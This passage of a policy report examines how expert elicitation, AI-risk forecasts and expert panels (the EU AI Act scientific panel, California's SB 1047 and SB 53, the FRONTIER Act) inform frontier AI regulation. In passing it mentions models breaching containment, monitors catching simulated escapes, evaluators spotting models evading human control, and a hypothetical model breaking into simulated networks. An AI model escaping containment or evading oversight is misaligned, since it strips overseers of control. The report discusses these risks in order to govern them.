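They multiply this by twice the number of questions, which gives 6.2, and look up the result in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 10 percent of the time, so B scores 0.10. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten didn't contain the true answer. C's score is below the 0.05 cutoff used here, so C's estimate doesn't count.

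The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 percent, while a plain average of the three experts gives 35 percent. If a law required extra safeguards when the estimated risk was above 10 percent, the choice of method would determine whether they were required.

A single quiz question could also change the outcome. If one of the two true answers below B's range had fallen just inside it, B's calibration score would have been 0.31 and B's weight 43 percent. The combined estimate would then be 11.5 percent, above the limit. A panel using Cooke's method needs enough questions that no single answer has this much effect, and it should publish how much the result changes when a question is left out.

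Good evidence supports weighting experts by performance. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. That comparison gives performance weights an advantage, because it scores them on the same questions used to set them. Organizers can rarely check the estimates they wanted, because they asked experts about questions whose answers nobody knew. *Expert elicitation*, which covers the same period, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so credentials are a poor substitute for testing.

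Expert elicitation is difficult to apply to AI because few people understand both frontier models and a field such as virology. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised both this shortage and the cost of elicitation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models as simulated experts, which would be much cheaper, but some of the workshop participants worried that the approach lacks empirical validation. A regulator using it would also have to explain why it trusted one AI model's estimate of the danger from another.

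A deeper problem is that organizers can find many test questions with known answers about laboratory trials or software attacks, but none about AI systems taking control from humanity. An expert who is well calibrated on the available questions might be no better than anyone else at estimating that risk.

### How far experts agree about AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives the figures for AI.

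AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the latest one in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025.

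| Study | Participants | Outcome estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 80 domain experts | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters | Same | Median 0.38% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% (10% for one wording) |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
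| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by late 2030 | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The two groups' estimates in the tournament differed by a factor of eight. The groups exchanged arguments for months, with rewards for both accuracy and persuading others, but their estimates barely converged. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asked whether bad incentives might explain the gap. The organizers couldn't reward accuracy on the main question in the ordinary way, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

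The AI Impacts surveys reached many more people, but only about 10 percent of those invited to the latest one replied, and it probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put full automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years later, even though the two sound like nearly the same event.

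Saeri and colleagues' results look the most alarming, partly because their threshold for catastrophe is lower. The threshold is also uneven, since it can be met by either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The 24 risks also overlap, and an AI-designed bioweapon could belong to at least two of them. If 18 risks were independent at 10 percent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent, and the panel probably did not mean that. The researchers present the numbers as a summary of experts' beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

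Specialists don't see the danger as negligible, although these studies differ on how likely it is. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Even 0.38 percent is far higher than the roughly one in four million chance that would pass the FRONTIER Act's benefit test in the earlier example.

### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but the dates for some forecasts of AI progress by the same kinds of people have passed, and most of those forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

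AI researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September.

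Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on total output or employment by now.

This record is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimate, because people who expect slow progress have less reason to expect a catastrophe this century. It doesn't show that the higher estimates are right. Capabilities could advance quickly while safeguards keep up, and someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may know little about how governments would respond to a dangerous system.

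### How fast judgments move

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had moved its dates later and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On August 16, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

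Less than three months later, on November 10, the group sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

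They were reacting mainly to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this they calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction in *Quickly, There’s No Time* but was less confident, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thought people should have revised their views months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying about their internal progress.

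METR's estimate was a judgment with a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. When several forecasters revise their views because of the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had relied on different findings. But ignoring the report for the sake of consistency would be worse. If an expert panel reports only once a year, its opinions could be badly out of date within a quarter, so a law should let the panel revise them whenever important evidence appears.

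### What a law can ask for

A regulator can reasonably ask a panel for a probability when the panel has relevant data, such as how often a monitor catches simulated escapes. A probability is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model poses too great a risk of extinction because, as in the FRONTIER Act example, the decision can depend on differences too small for anyone to estimate. Ranges are more useful. If every panel member puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack above 1 percent, the regulator has a strong reason to act even if the members disagree on the exact figure.

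Experts can often rank dangers they can't measure, as Rasmussen's team did. A ranking helps a regulator decide what to inspect first or which safeguard a developer should fix, but it can't show whether even the top risk is large enough to justify stopping a release. Small gaps between ranked risks also mean little. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophe and competitive races between developers a 16.6 percent chance, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

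A yes-or-no judgment against a threshold works best for quick decisions, provided the question is specific. Scientists should judge whether a model could enable a team without specialist training to produce a particular pathogen. Whether the model is "safe enough" also depends on how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits, which elected officials should decide. The legislature or regulator should therefore set the threshold, and the panel should judge whether a model crosses it.

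The panel should also have to publish its reasons and any dissents, with only the redactions that security requires. Lewis's group broadly endorsed the fault-tree method, but one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, added a footnote doubting that the method could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. If the law had required only the majority's answer, the regulator would not have seen his doubt.

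## The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's panel of 60 outside experts can formally warn the AI Office that a general-purpose model is dangerous, but it can't order a company to do anything. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for these models, and it decides whether to act on the panel's warnings, which are called qualified alerts.

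Under Article 68 of the Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*), the panel also advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk category, helps develop ways to test what models can do, and assists national regulators that ask for support. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

The Act created two other advisory bodies, neither of which can issue a qualified alert. The AI Board represents the governments of the member states. The Advisory Forum advises on the whole Act, including technical standards. It has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026).

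### Sixty members and their passports

The Commission opened applications on June 16, 2025, and appointed the panel on June 1, 2026. More than 1,000 people applied, a Czech university spokesman said in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

The regulation caps the panel at 60 members and sets quotas by nationality. Each of the 27 member states, plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have at least one member if suitable candidates apply, and can have no more than three. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else.

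The member list published by the European Commission has 49 nationals of European Economic Area (EEA) countries and 11 others. The 11 are two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and one member each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 EEA countries without a member.

Most members are academics. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës, head of the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, as vice-chair.

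Many of the panel's members already knew one another. The University of Cambridge lists the chair and four other members as current or former members of one research center, and ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its members on the panel. Several panelists come from organizations that focus on severe AI risks, so a developer might complain that the panel is too inclined to issue alerts. The voting rule offers some protection, because those panelists can't issue an alert without support from lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists who came to the subject in other ways.

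### Conflicts of interest

The regulation bars panel members from working for any provider of AI systems, or having a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omits the condition about independence and bars any contractual relationship with a provider. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, though the Commission presumably doesn't read it that way.

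Applicants must also fill in a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes if it appoints them. The declaration covers the previous five years of jobs, consulting and research funding, including funding for the applicant's institution. Applicants must also declare any current holding of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the field, and any interests of close relatives that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence. A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. The Commission can reject them, or appoint them but keep them out of certain discussions and votes.

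The ban is harder to apply to people who work for outside evaluators than to people who work for developers. Charlotte Stix, a panel member, was at Apollo Research when Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) published a report on loss of control. Apollo tests models for developers, including OpenAI. An employee of such a firm may have no personal contract with a developer, but the firm depends on developers for access. The ban doesn't clearly cover that situation, although the declaration should reveal it.

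If the panel excluded all evaluators, it would lose some of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models. It makes more sense for evaluators to sit out decisions about their employers' clients. But an alert needs votes from a majority of all the panel's members, including those who sit out. If ten of the 60 members sat out, 31 of the other 50, or 62 percent, would have to vote for the alert.

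### How a qualified alert works

Members can begin preparing an alert at any time without being asked. Under Article 90 (European Commission, *Article 90*), they need "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. This is a fairly low standard, so members don't have to prove that the model is dangerous, but a general worry that AI is advancing too fast wouldn't be enough.

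The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and contributors to help. The rapporteur and contributors draft the alert, which must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The alert can include evidence that panel members gathered themselves.

At least 31 of the 60 members must approve an alert. The regulation requires the panel to include a "silence procedure" in its voting rules, under which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. This could make approval much faster if the panel used it for alerts. The regulation doesn't provide for dissenting opinions. Unless the panel chooses to report the vote, the AI Office might not know whether it was 31 to 29 or unanimous.

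The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information from the company, evaluate the model or request safety measures. If it asks the panel for more information before deciding, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The AI Office could therefore ask on day 13 and have another two weeks after the answer arrives.

If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. The Commission may also use the alert as a basis for designating the model as one with systemic risk, which makes the full set of safety duties apply. The Commission could eventually impose fines or restrict sales.

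If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require the office to tell the panel or the public why. This omission is strange because the office must give reasons when it refuses to request information for the panel, which is usually a much less important decision.

### Requesting information and testing models

The panel can't itself demand documents from a company. The rapporteur for a panel task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them if at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) agree. The rapporteur must show that the task requires the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary.

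The AI Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the company's interest in protecting trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees that the information is necessary, the regulation allows it to prepare a request for the Commission to issue but does not require it to. The Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions.

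When the company supplies the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors, usually three people in total, can read them, for a limited time and under security conditions. If the documents lead to an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members who approve it must rely on those three people's account of them. Restricting access is a reasonable way to protect information such as details of how a model helped make a pathogen. But the other members have to trust the judgment of the rapporteur, whom the Commission chooses.

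Members can examine a model much more directly under Article 92, which lets the Commission evaluate models and appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, as well as its source code. The Commission decides whether to hold an evaluation and whom to appoint, so the panel can't appoint its own members.

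Before the Commission appoints a panel member as an evaluator, the regulation requires it to consider whether the job would affect the member's current work for the panel, and to reassign that work if necessary. This rule protects the panel's advice, but it doesn't prevent a member's panel work from biasing the evaluation. A member who drafted an alert about a model might be reluctant to find that the alert was wrong, so the Commission should normally choose someone else to evaluate that model.

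| | Qualified alert | Information request | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Panel members | Rapporteur for a task | Commission |
| Votes needed on a panel of 60 | 31 | 20 | None |
| Who decides what happens | AI Office | AI Office and Commission | Commission |
| Time limit for the decision | Two weeks once complete | Two weeks once complete | None in the regulation |
| Reasons required for refusing | No | Yes | Not applicable |

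### An alert about a model below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations

The model's training compute is 40 percent below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so the Act doesn't presume that the model poses systemic risk. In January 2027 the company starts selling access to it in the EU. Two panel members test it as ordinary customers and find that it can break into 14 of 20 simulated company networks without human help. Other models of its size break into about three, and a leading model trained with over 30 times as much compute breaks into 15.

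The members can still issue an alert, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes designation as one possible result of an alert. The members would be wise to cite both grounds in Article 90, because the Act's designation procedure refers specifically to alerts about a concrete risk.

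The process might take this long:

- March 1: the two members circulate a draft with their test results.
- March 12: 34 members approve the alert, and the panel sends it to the AI Office.
- March 24: the AI Office asks how much the testers' own software helped the model.
- March 31: the panel answers, so the alert is now complete.
- April 14: on the last day allowed, the AI Office decides to demand information and gives the company three weeks.
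- May 5: the company replies, and the Commission can start considering whether to designate the model.

More than nine weeks have passed since the first draft, and customers have been able to use the model throughout.

The company would probably argue that simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. An official evaluation could settle that, but Article 92 lets the Commission investigate systemic risks this way only if the model is already in the systemic-risk category. The Commission might therefore have to designate the model based on the members' tests before it could use that power. The other reason it can evaluate a model is to check compliance when the company's documents aren't enough, but a company below the threshold has few duties to comply with.

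Even with these delays, the alert gives the EU law an advantage over the American state laws. This model is far below their threshold of 10^26 operations, and no expert or official could bring it under those laws without new legislation. The alert also partly addresses the problem Kaplan's figures revealed, that companies can train leading models with less compute than legislators expected. The Commission can designate a model without an alert, but the panel may notice one worth designating before the Commission's staff do.

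### What the panel has done since June 2026

The panel held a special meeting on October 9 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed models escaping control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

After that meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Asking about every case is particularly useful because it covers near misses that the companies may not have had to report. The Commission hasn't identified which questions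 came from the panel, so it's hard to tell how much the members added.

In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including Chinese ones. The office also gave them guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

On November 18, Ó hÉigeartaigh briefed the member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Five days later, nearly six months after it started, the panel met in person for the first time. Members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

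The Commission mentioned no qualified alert in its account of that meeting. The panel may have issued one privately, since the regulation requires the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations but doesn't clearly require it to publish alerts.

### Dependence on the Commission

The panel's biggest weakness is its dependence on the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on the members' recommendation, and decides whether to renew their terms. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. Members also have to ask the AI Office for evidence about a company, even if they think the Office is being too lenient with that company.

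Article 68 of the AI Act forbids the panel's members to take instructions from anyone, and they can prepare an alert without the Commission's permission. They can also test any model on the market. If the AI Office keeps refusing their requests for information, the governments on the AI Board will learn of the refusals.

These protections work reasonably well for released models, but not for models that only the developer can use. An unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face breach, and no panel member could have tested it as a customer. The regulation doesn't give the panel automatic access to the incident reports and unredacted model reports that developers send the AI Office. Members can't get documents from a company until the Commission appoints a rapporteur.

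Letting a few panel members with security clearance read those reports as they arrive would help more than changing how the Commission picks the chair. The Commission should also have to give the panel written reasons for closing an alert. The reasons could omit trade secrets and would usually need only two or three pages.

### Speed and part-time members

The October meeting came 80 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. By the panel's in-person meeting in November, forecasters had sharply shortened their timelines for superhuman AI researchers. The panel could easily fall behind AI developments if it needs several months to agree on its work program.

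Some of the delay had little to do with the panel's design. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models only on August 2. The breach was also public knowledge, so the AI Office would have learned little from an alert. In an emergency, a member could call the AI Office the same day, and the Commission could act without waiting for a vote. The formal procedure matters more when officials don't already agree that there is a problem.

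Most members have other full-time jobs, and the pay rules discourage them from investigating risks on their own initiative. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so the two members in the example would have tested the model and drafted the alert without pay.

The AI Office uses contractors as well as the panel. The Commission has hired METR and other specialists to help spot signs of models evading human control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a tender worth €9.08 million for technical help with assessing risks and monitoring compliance. Contractors can spend months testing a model, and the panel's 60 part-time members cover more subjects than a small permanent team could.

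But contractors do the work the AI Office orders, so they are a poor substitute for members who can raise dangers the office has overlooked. The Commission could pay for work on an alert once a third of the members agree that the concern deserves investigation. That would cost little and would stop members from billing for every concern they have.

### People the rules keep out

Developers' employees know the most about frontier models, but the panel can't include them. Some of what they know, such as how a training method affects a model's behavior, may never be published. Without them, the panel could misread a test result or spend weeks on a problem developers have already solved.

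Excluding developers' current employees still seems right, because the panel can trigger an investigation of their employer or its competitors. The panel can hold hearings with developers' staff, and former employees can join the panel. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the Commission should try to recruit some who left a developer recently. Those who still hold a large stake in a company could sit out decisions that affect it.

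The leading developers are American and Chinese, but the panel has only two American members and one Chinese member. The limit on foreign members didn't prevent the Commission from appointing another, because it filled only 11 of the 12 places open to them. This weakens the objection to the limit.

Nationality is also a poor guide to where panel members work. Of the three Italians, one works at Oxford and another at Cambridge, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. The Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese members count as outsiders by nationality, although a German research institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, announced their selection.

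The cap of three members per European country may do more harm. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have all reached it, so the Commission would have to turn down another German who specialised in biological weapons, even if nobody on the panel knew the subject as well. Governments are more likely to accept a warning from a panel that includes their own scientists, but the guarantee of one seat per country already provides for that. The Commission can also appoint someone from another country to one of the remaining places, but it would be simpler to let it exceed the cap when the panel lacks a particular skill.

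## Expert advisers in American law and in other countries

No American frontier law in force gives outside experts a standing role like that of the EU's panel. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have gone further than the EU by creating a board that could block the state's rules, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Since then, experts have mostly advised the politicians who write American frontier laws rather than the officials who apply them.

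### The board in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency from January 2026. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. One would have come from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. The other three would have been experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee could have chosen anyone for the last two seats.

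The board would have had more power than an advisory body. Each year from 2027, the agency would have had to update the compute thresholds, write binding rules for audits and issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. None of these could have taken effect without the board's approval.

But the board couldn't write rules itself, and the section that created it gave it no right to test a model or read a developer's documents. If a worrying model had fallen just below the compute threshold, the board could have approved a lower threshold once the agency proposed one, but it couldn't have done anything about that particular model.

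Members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. That would have made the industry seat hard to fill, since employees of the leading laboratories usually own shares in them. The seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller AI company.

The rules on dismissal were weaker, because members served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. A governor who disliked the board's decisions could have removed five of the nine. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would have protected the members better than a ban on taking instructions.

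An earlier version of the bill placed a new Frontier Model Division under the board, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis. Bustamante reported that Senator Wiener dropped the division in August 2024 in response to industry advice. The board remained in the bill, but without the specialist staff who would have worked under it.

Newsom (2024) mentioned the board in his veto message without objecting to it. He worried instead that the bill would give the public a false sense of security, because small, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether an expert board would have worked.

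### The report that shaped SB 53

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the study that Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047. They released a draft in March 2025 and collected comments before finishing it. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who now sit on the EU's panel, and Gillian Hadfield, one of the four advisers Newsom convened in 2026.

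In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles for legislators and took no position on any bill. They argued that legislators should not wait for observed harm and should also use evidence from modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries. This was their answer to a common objection to frontier laws, that nobody can base a rule on evidence of catastrophes that haven't happened. They also wanted laws to generate new evidence, because so little of what companies know is public.

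SB 53 followed some of this advice more closely than the rest.

| Advice in the report | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Require companies to publish information about safety | Requires safety frameworks and release reports |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Collect reports of harm after release | Requires reports of critical safety incidents |
| Give outside evaluators legal safe harbors | Contains no safe harbor |
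| Let government update thresholds or replace the metrics | Requires annual recommendations, which the legislature can ignore |

SB 53's findings cite the report and testimony from legislative hearings. The California governor's office called the law "responsive to the recommendations", which is true of its disclosure rules. But the bill had also included independent audits from 2030 and would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation. The legislature removed both provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to the *SB 53* analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

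By then the experts had finished their report, and they had no formal role in the negotiations that followed. A temporary group can shape the first draft of a law, but legislators don't have to ask it what a late amendment would do. The group also couldn't demand unpublished test results from developers, so it had to rely on public research and whatever companies chose to share.

### Annual reviews by officials

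To keep the law up to date, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The first report is due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the law's compute threshold.

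The department must take into account the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, but it doesn't have to convene a panel. It must also consider how simple a definition is, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check that it applies. The first two considerations favor a compute threshold, but the third counts against one because most laboratories keep their training compute secret.

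Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that any change needs a vote of the legislature. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the department's recommendation. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold annual gain in efficiency. At that rate, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it would be six times too high when it took effect.

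New York and Illinois also leave this work to officials and don't appear to require an expert body. From 2028, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the RAISE Act, according to the New York State Senate's text. The office can also make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the department can charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. The department could use that money to hire specialists.

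Under the act published by the Illinois General Assembly, the state's emergency management agency will produce a similar report from 2029, in consultation with the attorney general. The outside auditors described in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) will check individual companies' compliance, but have no duty to advise the state on whether its law is adequate.

California considered another commission in 2026, this time to set standards for AI auditors. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill in which the commission would have seven members. Only one would have to be an academic who had researched AI safety. The others would represent large and small AI businesses, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. Such a commission could judge whether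 an audit standard was fair and workable, but would have to get most of its scientific expertise from working groups.

### The FRONTIER Act's panels

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with expert panels in a single clause. The panels would advise the under secretary of commerce only on the licenses of independent verification organizations, not on whether a model is safe.

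The clause doesn't specify how many experts a panel needs, what they can read or whether their advice is published. It requires procedures for forming panels but doesn't clearly require the under secretary to consult one before each decision. The bill's rules on conflicts of interest cover the verification organizations but not the panel members.

An organization might apply for a license with a plan to measure biological risk using 200 multiple-choice questions. A panel of virologists could advise the under secretary to refuse the license, because a model might do badly on the questions and still guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. The advice would be valuable because a poor method would affect every model the organization assessed.

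But if the organization improved its plan and got the license, the panel would have no role in its later assessments. A virologist on the panel who came to believe that a model was dangerous would have no formal way to warn the government. In the EU, the same scientist could start preparing a qualified alert.

A panel might still have to judge whether a model was safe enough when advising the under secretary on whether to revoke an organization's license. One ground for revocation is that a model the organization verified has failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. But the organization can keep its license if it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The panel would therefore be more likely to hear about a dangerous model when the organization had missed the danger than when the developer had ignored a warning.

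The panels would also have no guaranteed role in an emergency. The secretary of commerce would have to consult only the under secretary before ordering a developer to suspend a model. Congress could fix much of this by letting panel members send the under secretary a warning about any frontier model and requiring the under secretary to answer in writing within two weeks.

### What federal law would add

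The FRONTIER Act doesn't exempt its panels from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, the general law on outside groups that advise federal agencies. That law would fill some of the gaps in the bill.

Before a committee meets, the agency must file a charter setting out its task, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The committee expires after two years unless the agency renews it or a statute sets a different period. A federal official must approve each agenda and attend each meeting, and can end a meeting at any time. The department could therefore keep a panel from discussing a particular subject.

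The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work the committee does. The law doesn't specify which points of view matter. For a panel on biological weapons, the department could balance virologists who trust current tests against those who don't, or scientists against developers' employees. Courts have rarely forced an agency to change its choice. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to a food safety committee that had no consumer representatives, and one judge thought the law gave courts no usable standard for judging balance.

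Experts who serve as individuals usually become special government employees. Criminal law bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless the agency grants a waiver because it needs their expertise. The bill does not address panel members' conflicts of interest, but these rules would largely make up for that.

Meetings must be open to the public, normally with 15 days' notice, although an agency can shorten the notice in exceptional circumstances. It can also close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets. A panel could therefore debate in public whether multiple-choice questions are a good test of biological risk, then read the questions in private to avoid helping developers train models to pass the test.

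The FRONTIER Act exempts evaluators' assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption doesn't clearly cover the testing plans in their license applications. The department would probably have to protect the plans as trade secrets or classify them. It would be safer for Congress to extend the exemption to them.

The 1972 law includes a duty to respond, but it wouldn't help these panels. When a committee that advises the president issues a public report, the president must tell Congress within a year what action he proposes or why he proposes none. The duty doesn't cover committees that advise an under secretary, and a year would be too long to wait for a response to a warning about a frontier model.

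Agencies can avoid these rules by hiring a contractor to select and run a panel. In 1999 a federal appeals court accepted that arrangement for a panel reviewing the Environmental Protection Agency's work on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer.

Advisers also have little protection from dismissal. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees. They included members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks.

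### A commission to advise Congress

In October 2026, Zoë Baird proposed a commission to help Congress design a law (*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird, 2026). Baird was an adviser to President Biden's commerce secretary and had earlier run the Markle Foundation. Her commission would include the leaders of congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of companies, including AI developers. It would have six months to produce a first report.

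She wants it to answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI risk, and what capacity does it need?
- What are developers and the businesses that use their models responsible for, and how should government enforce those duties?
- How should companies, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

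Baird cites the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. A private Markle task force began in April 2002 and within six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence. Many of its ideas later became law. But the official 9/11 Commission took about 20 months, so the example doesn't show that a congressional commission could report in six.

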